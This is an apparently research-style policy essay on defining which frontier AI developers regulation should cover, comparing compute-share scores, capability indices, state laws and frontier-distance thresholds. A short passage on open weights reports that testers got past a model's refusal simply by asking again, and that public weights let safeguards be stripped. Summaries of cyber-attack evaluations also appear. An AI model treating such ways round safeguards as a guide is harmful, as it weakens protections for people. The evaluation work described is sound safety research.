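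A model can lead in one field and trail in another. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in attacking a simulated company network, where it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

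These lags are all measured between public releases. The leading labs don't always release their strongest models, as Epoch AI points out, so their true lead is probably longer.

### Few chips, nearly the same models

You couldn't tell from shares of computing power that the followers are this close. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The world total was about 20 million H100e, so Chinese companies owned about 1 million, while OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million.

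The 5% is on the low side, because it leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also estimates from customs records that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and rented capacity, and puts China's total at 2.8 million H100e, about an eighth of the world total.

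Suppose China's six leading AI firms divided all of this compute equally and joined the sample of five American labs. Each would score 234 bp if they had 1 million H100e between them, or 523 bp if they had 2.8 million. Both scores are too high, since many other Chinese companies also use AI chips. Yet even these scores are far below the 2,000 bp cut-off from the earlier examples, although the best of the six firms are only months behind.

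Single training runs show the same mismatch. In Epoch AI's index data, xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147.4 and took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 and took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 86 times less. The margins of error overlap, so the two models are best treated as equal.

The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to close the gap. Average algorithmic progress over half a year explains a factor of less than two. Moonshot may also have used its chips better than xAI did, and followers can learn from the leaders' published research or train on answers from the leaders' models (distillation). Computing power remains a reasonable indicator of a developer's scale but a poor one of who has a particular capability.

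### Shares need a true zero

A regulator would have trouble scoring capability directly by dividing each developer's best index value by the sample total, because a share only makes sense for a quantity with a true zero, a point at which there is none of it. A lab with no chips has 0 H100e, and a lab with 2 million has twice as much as a lab with 1 million. Temperature in degrees Celsius has no such zero, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

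Capability indices resemble degrees Celsius. Epoch AI set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and it warns that absolute values "are meaningless by themselves". Take two developers whose best models have 150 and 140 points. Their shares are 52% and 48%. If Epoch AI had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0 points instead of 130, the same two models would have 20 and 10 points, and the shares would be 67% and 33%. In general, if c is the number that someone subtracts from both values, the first developer's share is

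(150 − c) ÷ (290 − 2c)

Choosing a suitable c below 140 can make this any share between 50% and 100%. If c were 130, a developer whose best model had 125 points would get a negative share.

Better data would not help, because no test result depends on where the zero is. In the model that CAISI fits to its tests, the probability of solving a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the capability of the AI model, δ is the difficulty of the task, and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 1,000 to every θ and every δ leaves all the probabilities as they were.

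Percentage gaps between model ratings are arbitrary because they depend on where the scale starts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and Alibaba 1,449, a gap of 3.6%. If the scale started 1,000 points lower, the gap would be 11%, but Anthropic's model would still win about 58% of the votes between the two. The 2.7% gap in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which reports on the same index, therefore means little to readers who don't know the scale.

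An index with no zero can be converted into a measure that has one, such as task length. When Epoch AI introduced the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly doubled the length of the tasks a model could complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures in hours of human work. A gain of 10 points therefore meant tasks about four times as long.

| What the shares are based on | Developer at 150 points | Developer at 140 points |
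|---|---|---|
| Points as published | 52% | 48% |
| Points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 33% |
| Length of tasks | 80% | 20% |

Task length, in the last row, has a true zero, but nobody has shown that danger grows in proportion to it. A model that can work for four hours might be no more useful to a bomb-maker than a model that can work for one hour, or it might be the first that is useful at all.

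The percentage of tasks solved has a true zero as well, but shares based on it depend on how hard the tasks are. On CAISI's hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%, which gives shares of 69% and 31%. In a mathematics contest, they solved 99% and 96%, which gives almost equal shares. A regulator could produce nearly any gap between the shares by choosing easier or harder tests.

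### From one holder to ten

Suppose someone could tell exactly which labs have a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through an attack on a power grid. At first one lab has it and scores 10,000 bp. A few years later ten labs have it to the same degree, and each scores 1,000 bp.

If each holder independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a serious accident or enabling serious misuse, the chance of at least one such event among n holders that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 1% for one holder and 9.6% for ten.

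| Holders | Score of each (bp) | Chance of at least one event per year | Reduction if one holder gave up the capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 4.9% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.6% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 63.4% | 0.37 |

The last column is the fairest measure of what a single lab contributes to the danger. When the number of holders rises from one to ten, that measure falls by 9%, while the lab's score falls by 90%. With a cut-off of 2,000 bp, the first five holders would all be listed. Once a sixth lab acquired the capability, each would score 1,667 bp and none would be listed.

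The numbers depend on the assumptions, especially that the models fail independently. If all ten models had the same flaw and failed together, the chance of an event would stay at 1%, though the event might be worse. Developers who gain the capability later may also be more careless than the first. If the other nine each had a 3% chance, the chance of at least one event would be about 25%.

Misuse adds a complication because a new lab gives existing criminals another place to try without adding new criminals. If each lab stops a given attacker 90% of the time, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting through when there is one lab and a 65% chance when there are ten, again assuming independence.

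Better defences can offset the risk added by more holders. To keep the total at 1% with ten holders, they would have to cut the risk per holder to about a tenth of its earlier level. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare these defences. Four to eight months is enough to fix a lot of software, but very little time to replace a power grid's control systems.

The 32-step attack on which Kimi K3 fell behind, called "The Last Ones", is a small real example. It runs through a network of about 20 computers, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Four closed models had completed it by July 2026, the best in six or seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI then found that Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. If each successful model counted equally, the first four models' shares would each fall from 2,500 to 2,000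 bp, even though they were no worse at breaking into networks. The simulated network has no active defenders, so the result only shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly protected systems.

Moonshot had announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights, and once weights are public, nobody can count who has them. Anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused one of AISI's tasks, AISI just asked again a few times. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

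### Why shares suit outages better

The same arithmetic makes sense when the risk is a service outage. Suppose one lab supplies all AI services and has a 1% chance per year of a long outage. Later, ten labs supply a tenth each, each with the same 1% chance. An outage somewhere becomes more likely, just as misuse does, but each outage affects only a tenth of the customers.

| | One lab | Ten labs |
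|---|---|---|
| Score of each lab | 10,000 bp | 1,000 bp |
| Chance of at least one outage per year | 1% | 9.6% |
| Customers affected by one outage | All | A tenth |
| Expected share of service lost per year | 1% | 1%, or less if customers can switch |
| Chance of at least one serious misuse per year | 1% | 9.6% |
| Harm from one misuse | Full | Full |
| Expected number of serious misuses per century | 1 | 10 |

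If one of ten equally sized labs failed, the other nine could take over its customers by expanding by 11%, whereas a sole supplier's customers would have no other lab to turn to. Each of the ten labs' failures would therefore do at most a tenth of the damage of a sole supplier's failure, so a score of 1,000 bp for each lab is about right and perhaps too high.

Extra suppliers don't benefit the victims of a misused model in this way. An attack on a power grid does the same damage whether one lab or ten could have built the model the attacker used.

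### Leaders meet new dangers first

Supporters of relative scoring can still argue that the leaders deserve the most attention. The performance effect means that the developers with the largest budgets will usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, before anyone has experience with them and before defenders have had time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers helps with the most severe risks, "at least for a time". A score based on shares of computing power would pick out roughly these developers.

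This is a good argument for testing the leaders' models early and thoroughly. But in this argument, the leader is dangerous because its model has reached a new level, and its share of the sample only helps predict who will get there first. A rule could instead use the level itself, for example by covering every developer whose model completes "The Last Ones" in at least one of ten attempts. The leader would come under this rule first, as the argument requires, and would stay under it when followers reached the same level and came under it too. The share rule would stop covering the leader once they caught up. A rule based on level also needs no true zero, because a model either passes the test or doesn't.

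Timing is another reason for such a rule. With the two-year delay used for banks, a requirement based on who led at the end of 2025 would start at the beginning of 2028. If the followers stayed four to eight months behind, they would by then have had the leaders' end-of-2025 capabilities for well over a year.

A lab's size still matters, as well as the capability level of its models. Of two labs with equally dangerous models, the one that can run a hundred times as many copies can do more damage if it loses control of them, and can also do more to help defenders. A regulator might reasonably add requirements for large fleets, but that is no reason to exempt the smaller lab.

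Open weights are the hardest case for a rule about levels. If a developer keeps its model on its own computers, the regulator can require tests and safeguards, and can order the model withdrawn if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so the rule has to apply before release. If the model is published in another country, that country's government has to cooperate.

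## Who belongs in the sample

A regulator can apply a capability test to one model at a time, but cannot calculate a share without first deciding which firms' amounts to add up for the denominator. That decision also determines how high a given cut-off is relative to the average score, which is always 10,000 bp divided by the number of firms. The average is 133 bp for 75 banks and 2,000 bp for five labs.

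### A cut-off for five firms

The bank cut-off of 130 bp is 97.5% of the average in a sample of 75. If a regulator used 130 bp for the five labs, it would designate any lab with more than about 80,000 H100e. xAI, the smallest, had almost eight times that many at the end of 2025. The regulator could instead set the cut-off at 97.5% of the labs' average, or 1,950 bp. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would then qualify, and Anthropic would fall 8 bp short.

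Tying the cut-off to the average has the drawback that small newcomers can move it, and the problem grows with their number. Suppose the regulator adds China's six leading AI firms and credits them with 1 million H100e between them. The American labs' scores fall by 14%, but the average falls from 2,000 to 909 bp and the cut-off from 1,950 to 886. As a result, Anthropic, with 1,670 bp, and Meta, with 1,397, qualify and face new requirements, while xAI falls just below the cut-off with 863.

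Bank regulators avoid such jumps by keeping the number of banks in the sample near 75. Libertucci and colleagues put the number of banks above the €200 billion disclosure line at 86 in 2013 and 107 in 2022. If the sample had included all of them, the average score would have fallen from 116 to 93 bp. A cut-off of 130 bp would have risen from 1.12 to 1.39 times the average, even though no one had decided to make the rule more lenient.

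The Basel Committee explains that banks above the line but outside the sample do not count towards the denominators and receive no score. In effect there are three lists: banks that publish their figures, banks whose figures enter the denominators, and banks that must hold extra capital. A bank can move between lists. At the end of 2023, Bank of Ningbo published its figures but was outside the main sample. A year later it was in the sample, and its figures counted towards the denominators.

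A fixed line would fail much faster for AI. At the end of 2024, each of the five labs had more than 200,000 H100e, so a line at that level would have described the group well. But a developer that had 48,000 H100e then and grew as fast as the five labs would have crossed the line by the end of 2025, and one with 12,000 would cross it a year later. A fixed count of developers avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the number. Five is just the number of developers Epoch AI has estimates for.

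### The sample as a self-contained universe

Libertucci and colleagues object that the bank sample is self-contained, and they tested how much this matters by adding the smaller banks that publish figures. Within the official sample, the G-SIBs' share fell mainly in complexity, where their share of trading and available-for-sale securities dropped from 77% to 63% between 2013 and 2022. Their share of most other indicators was broadly constant. But their share of the total for all reporting banks fell in every indicator, because the smaller banks had grown so much. The smaller banks' share of securities outstanding, for instance, rose from 4% to 13%.

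A sample of the five AI labs leaves out far more. OpenAI has 28% of their combined computing power but used only 10% to 15% of the computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By then, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Much of the computing power outside the five labs is probably used to recommend posts and advertisements, generate images and video, or run models from smaller developers.

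The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, while the five labs' stock grew 4.2-fold. The next table uses an assumed world total of 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 and a third as many a year earlier. The last two columns show each lab's computing power as a share of those totals.

| Lab | Change in share-of-sample score, 2025 (bp) | Score against world total, end-2024 (bp) | Score against world total, end-2025 (bp) |
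|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +212 | 724 | 1,089 |
| Google DeepMind | −281 | 788 | 989 |
| Anthropic | +517 | 392 | 744 |
| Meta | −66 | 465 | 623 |
| xAI | −381 | 381 | 384 |
| All five | 0 | 2,749 | 3,829 |

DeepMind and Meta lost share within the sample but gained share of the world's computing power. xAI lost more than a quarter of its score, even though its computing power grew about as fast as the world's. The five labs' combined share of the world total rose from about 27% to 38%, which no score based on the sample alone could measure.

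If all five labs' computing power kept growing a third faster than the world's, their scores within the sample would not change, but in less than three and a half years they would need every AI chip in operation. In a similar example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would go from 20% of the world's computing power to about 80% within five years. The labs would have to slow down or chip production would have to speed up well before then.

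The world total is a good denominator for measuring how much of a scarce resource the leading labs control, but a poor one for judging how hard a lab would be to replace, because a chip used to rank photos is little help to a hospital that has lost its AI provider. Estimates of the world total also have a wide margin of error. If 12 million H100e were in operation instead of 16 million, OpenAI's score would be 1,453 bp. Growth common to the whole world would still cancel out of the scores.

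A single country could also be the reference system. Each of the six Chinese firms in the earlier example scores 234 bp in a sample that includes the American labs, but would score 1,667 bp in a sample of Chinese firms alone. Both figures can be useful, since China's government might want to know which domestic supplier's loss would do the country the most harm, even if none of them matters much globally. A country with no large developers would have nobody to put in such a sample, so its regulator would do better to measure use, for example the share of the country's banks and hospitals that rely on each foreign provider.

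### The lab or its parent company

DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of much larger companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used 1.58 million. Meta had 1.72 million of its own in operation and perhaps another 91,000 rented from cloud companies. Meta Superintelligence Labs used about 1 million of these. The next table shows how the scores change if the regulator counts the whole parent company.

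| Developer | Labs only (bp) | All of Google (bp) | All of Google and Meta (bp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,845 | 2,189 | 1,985 |
| Google | 2,584 | 4,294 | 3,896 |
| Anthropic | 1,942 | 1,494 | 1,356 |
| Meta | 1,626 | 1,251 | 2,063 |
| xAI | 1,004 | 772 | 701 |

Counting all of Google cuts OpenAI's share from 28% to 22%. Counting all of Meta as well puts OpenAI just below the 2,000 bp (20%) cut-off from earlier examples and Meta just above it. OpenAI would then avoid designation because the count includes chips that Meta uses to select what people see on Instagram.

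The last two columns count some chips twice, because Google's fleet includes chips that Anthropic rents. Amazon's own chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, which leaves roughly 650,000 H100e from all other sources. Even if Google supplied all of that, removing it from Google's total would only raise OpenAI's score in the middle column from 2,189 to about 2,380 bp.

Counting only the lab excludes chips used for advertising systems, which don't train frontier models. But the parent company can move those chips to frontier work, which is a reason to count the whole company. Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI in 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher." A regulator who counted only the lab would also have to trust the company's internal accounts. Google, for example, could lower DeepMind's score by assigning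 a research cluster to its search business. Epoch AI acknowledges that the boundary is blurred even without that intent, because some of DeepMind's work may support Google's older products.

Bank regulators moved towards counting more of each banking group in 2018, when they agreed to extend six indicators, including total exposures and Level 3 assets, to banks' insurance subsidiaries.

A reasonable compromise would be to count every chip the parent could give its lab without breaking a customer contract. About half of Google's AI computing power serves its cloud business, and by Epoch AI's central estimate, about 35% of that half runs DeepMind's models. If Google has committed the other 65% to outside customers, it could give DeepMind up to 2.3 million H100e. Google would then score 3,369 bp and OpenAI 2,543 bp. The regulator would need to see Google's cloud contracts, which an auditor can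 check, but would not need to know how Google divides the remaining chips among its own projects.

### The owner of the chips or their user

If a sample credited chips to their owners, OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost no share of it, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would make up most of it. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a sample of just these five, Google would score about 3,500 bp.

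Such a list would help show whose data centres the rest of the industry depends on, but it would be a strange list of AI developers. It would include Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle largely for chips that other companies use, and omit the developers of two of the most capable families of models.

Crediting chips to their user is also hard in some cases. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centres. When a customer runs Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon, the user of the chip could be Amazon, Anthropic or the customer. Epoch AI decides by looking at who pays for the computing power and who books the revenue. Anthropic pays for this computing power and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. OpenAI did not pay for the chips on which Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, and booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI does not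 count those chips as OpenAI's.

As a result, the sample treats the same activity differently depending on the contract. This affects about 10% of Anthropic's fleet, and the missing chips could add up to 25% to OpenAI's. The next table applies one rule to both labs.

| Treatment of models sold through cloud companies | OpenAI (bp) | Anthropic (bp) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow each lab's accounts | 2,845 | 1,942 |
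| Leave out for both | 2,901 | 1,783 |
| Count for both | 3,320 | 1,813 |

Either consistent rule raises OpenAI's score and lowers Anthropic's. Leaving the chips out suits a score that measures what a lab could train, because the lab may be unable to move them to research. Counting them suits a score for outages, because customers lose the service no matter which company pays for the electricity. Revenue is a weak guide in both cases. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, Microsoft has not shared with OpenAI what it earns from selling OpenAI's models, but a flaw in one of those models would affect Microsoft's customers just as much as before.

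### Developers at the edge of the sample

Epoch AI wants to cover the developers with the most computing power and those that have less but are still competitive in capability, such as the leading Chinese labs. So far it covers only the five American labs, because it knows the American industry better. That is a sensible way to begin a research project, but a regulator who copied the list would be choosing developers by what data is available.

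The list may be incomplete even among American companies. Epoch AI says it knows little about how much computing power Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models. If one of them used as much as xAI (615,000 H100e), it would belong in the sample, and each of the other five scores would fall by 9%.

A lab that releases nothing is easy to overlook because it has no customers or revenue, and nobody outside can test its models. It should score near zero for the risk of outages, but it may be as dangerous as a lab with a popular product when the risk is theft or loss of control. It should therefore report its computing power and be subject to safety rules. Separate lists, like the three that bank regulators keep, would make this possible, since a firm can be on one without being on the others.

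State projects raise a similar problem. State-owned banks can be G-SIBs, as China's five largest are, but a secret military programme would not report to a regulator. If such a programme had 1 million H100e and the regulator knew about it, adding that compute to the denominator would lower OpenAI's score from 2,845 to 2,446 bp. The regulator could include an estimate in the total without giving the programme a score. But OpenAI could not then check its own score, and the programme would do little to reduce the harm from an OpenAI outage, since the military is unlikely to take over OpenAI's customers.

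Firms that adapt other developers' models are the most numerous group. They use few chips, so adding even a thousand of them to the sample would barely change the denominator. But it would make any cut-off tied to the average share useless, because that average would fall from about 2,000 to about 10 basis points. These firms matter more for safety than for the arithmetic, because a firm can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it.

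### Two state laws and a register

Legislators have already had to answer many of these questions, because a law on frontier AI has to define whom it covers. The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines two levels of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

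Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Only the large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and tell the state what they find when they assess the risks of using their models internally.

The law counts operations for the company that trained the model, but revenue for the whole group under common control. A lab with no income of its own therefore counts as large if it belongs to a rich company. An independent lab that releases nothing and earns nothing never counts as large, however many chips it has.

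At 40% of their top speed, about 29,000 H100e can perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A developer with a fleet of that size would add 0.5% to the five-lab sample's total and score about 47 bp. California's rule therefore covers much smaller developers than any plausible share-based cut-off would. It still misses capable followers such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.5 Epoch AI estimates was trained with about a seventeenth of the operations needed to meet the rule's threshold.

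The definition may also miss the developers of fine-tuned models. A model's total includes both its original training and later fine-tuning, but a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing power to reach the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and another fine-tunes it with 10²⁵. The finished model exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but on a plain reading neither company is a frontier developer, though a court might read the clause differently.

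From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A share-of-sample score does badly on all three. A developer can't know its score until its rivals have counted their chips, the calculation depends on all the choices described above, and outsiders have only estimates with wide margins of error.

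New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law and give the state's Department of Financial Services rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical risk plans and transparency reports.

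Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a statement with New York's financial regulator that identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. California has no such requirement. Together, these statements will amount to a register of large developers, which is the nearest thing in American law to an assessment sample for AI.

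Large developers must also pay a pro rata share of the department's costs, which requires a denominator. If the department splits the costs equally among five developers, each pays 20%, and adding a sixth would lower that to 16.7%. If it splits them by size, it must choose a measure of size and decide whether to use DeepMind's own size or Google's.

### Choosing companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of using a training threshold. Their example wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

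Their main argument against training thresholds is that a model's abilities no longer depend mostly on its training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. What counts as training is also unclear. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed runs that the developer restarts, or the computing power used by earlier models to generate training data for the new one.

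They also object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because a law that applied only to developers whose models turned out to be dangerous would give developers a reason not to look for danger. This is a serious problem for any rule based on capability levels, including the suggestion to cover every developer whose model completes a certain simulated attack. A regulator could avoid this by using size to decide who must submit to testing, and the test results to decide which safeguards apply.

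A spending trigger gives a company a reason to split its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this, for example through the tests for common control in banking law. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Their reply is convincing for American companies, but less so for a group with laboratories in several countries, because a single regulator may never see its full accounts.

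Like the €200 billion threshold for banks, a fixed dollar threshold lets in more firms over time. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. At that rate, a developer that spent $200 million would reach $1 billion in about three years. If a developer's computing power quadrupled every year, it would grow by the same factor of five in 14 months. A spending threshold therefore needs adjusting less often than one based on chips or operations.

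*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines both approaches. It would cover a developer that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's cloud contracts, 10²⁶ operations cost about $93 million. The spending condition would therefore exclude few developers in the year they trained such a model. It would mainly release developers that trained one long ago and have since stopped.

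ARI would count models that a developer uses only internally. It would have the regulator review the training threshold on a fixed schedule, and eventually wants to replace that threshold with a definition based on capability. It also expects the number of covered developers to grow, and doubts that the government could keep examining all of them by itself.

The next table applies the rules to five invented firms.

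| Firm | Frontier developer in California | Large frontier developer in California | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion | ARI | Among the five largest users of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI division of a large advertising company, with 1 million H100e and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up without a product, with 150,000 H100e and a new model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
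| Follower with a nearly equal model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, spending $300 million a year | No | No | No | No | No |
| Firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model with 10²⁴ operations | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cloud company with 3 million H100e that trains no models | No | No | No | No | No |

The start-up exceeds Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger because 150,000 H100e cost about $1.8 billion a year at the same price. Only a list of chip owners would include the cloud company. The follower is the most worrying omission, since its model can do almost everything the leaders' models can.

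The exclusion of followers is partly deliberate. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also found that their models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may require new legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the many developers behind the frontier. They recommend heavy spending on defences and expect that the largest developers will still need their own rules.

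### Groups that choose their own members

Voluntary groups don't need a definition, because the members or the government pick the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments at the White House on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories are Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips to the others, and the owners of Epoch AI's five labs. No Chinese company signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing them.

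The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials showed it to selected technology companies but not to the public, and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for it to be published. Membership matters even when a rule is voluntary, because only the companies that have read the framework know how to prepare for a review.

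A third group is still forming. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three companies' plans on 15 September. They are modelling it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Counting only DeepMind's part of Google, the three companies have 74% of the five labs' computing power but about 28% of the world's.

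### Who would keep the list

If such a body also calculated share-of-sample scores, its members would be voting on each other's results. Counting all of Google would help OpenAI by lowering OpenAI's score from 2,845 to 2,189 bp, and hurt Google by raising Google's score from 2,584 to 4,294 bp. All three founders would gain from adding more developers to the denominators, as long as the cut-off stayed fixed. But if customers came to look for membership as a mark of quality, the founders might prefer to keep rivals out.

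*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares an industry-funded body with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid before the 2008 crisis by the issuers whose securities they rated. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones on its board, but critics still worry that its public members develop conflicts of interest over time. The paper therefore recommends that money from outside the industry fund the writing of standards, while AI companies pay for shared testing tools. The same division would suit a scoring system, in which developers could pay for the audits of their chip counts but have no say in whose chips enter the total.

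A government regulator would have fewer conflicts of interest but a smaller reach. New York can demand a statement from a company that operates a frontier model in the state, but it can't require a laboratory in Beijing to count its chips. The Basel Committee can rank Chinese, European and American banks together because supervisors from these places belong to it and pass on their banks' figures. AI has no comparable committee. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and suggest reserving seats on it for allied governments.

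A regulator could still include foreign developers in the denominators without their consent. It could estimate Chinese labs' figures from customs records and published research, much as supervisors do for banks that send no data. If it estimated that China's six leading firms had 1 million H100e, OpenAI's score would be 2,446 bp, and if it estimated 2.8 million, the score would be 1,952 bp. At a cut-off of 2,000 bp, OpenAI's designation would therefore depend on an estimate of how many chips smugglers had brought into China and how many chips Chinese companies were renting abroad.

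## Defining the frontier by distance from the leading model

A regulator needs no estimate of smuggled chips, or of any total, if it compares each model only with the largest one. Under a frontier-distance threshold, it covers every model whose training compute is within a set factor of the largest training run to date. If M is the largest run and d is the factor, the line lies at

L = M ÷ d

If the largest training run used 10 units and the line is set a factor of ten below it, the line is at 1 unit, so models trained with 10, 4 and 2 units are all in scope.

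Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call a threshold defined by distance from the leading model a frontier-connected threshold. In their example, the regulator fixes the threshold for three months at a time, and developers have extra reporting duties for every model above it that they train in those months. To tell whether its model is covered, a developer needs to know only the model's training compute and the leading model's.

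### How one large run releases smaller rivals

If another developer trains a model with 50 units, the line rises from 1 to 5, and the models with 4 and 2 units drop out of scope even though they haven't changed. The next table compares this rule with a share-of-sample score for the same runs. The cut-off is 1,000 bp, so both rules cover all three developers at the start. Each later row starts from the situation in the first row.

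| Event | Distance line | In scope by distance | Share scores (bp) | In scope by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 10, 4, 2 | 6,250, 2,500, 1,250 | 10, 4, 2 |
| Everyone trains a model ten times as large | 10 | 100, 40, 20 | 6,250, 2,500, 1,250 | 100, 40, 20 |
| Ten newcomers train models with 0.5 units each | 1 | 10, 4, 2 | 4,762, 1,905, 952, newcomers 238 each | 10, 4 |
| One newcomer trains a model with 50 units | 5 | 50, 10 | 7,576, 1,515, 606, 303 | 50, 10 |
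| The developers with 4 and 2 units merge | 1 | 10, 4, 2 | 6,250, 3,750 | 10, 4, 2 |

Neither rule's results change when every developer's compute grows by the same factor, because each rule divides a developer's compute by a quantity that grows at the same rate. The results differ when small developers join the sample. Adding ten developers with half a unit each pushes the 2-unit developer below the share cut-off but doesn't move the distance line. If the ten had 2 units each, the distance line would still not move and all thirteen models would be in scope under that rule, while the share rule would cover only the developers with 10 and 4 units.

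The 50-unit run removes the same two developers under both rules. A second 50-unit run would not affect the distance line further, but it would lower the 10-unit developer's score to 862 bp, so the share rule would remove that developer too.

### Grok-3 and the line in 2025

Something close to the 50-unit run happened in February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times as much as the previous record, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10²⁵. If the line were set at one-tenth of the leading model's compute, it would have risen from 5 × 10²⁴ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 3.6 × 10²⁵, would both have fallen below it.

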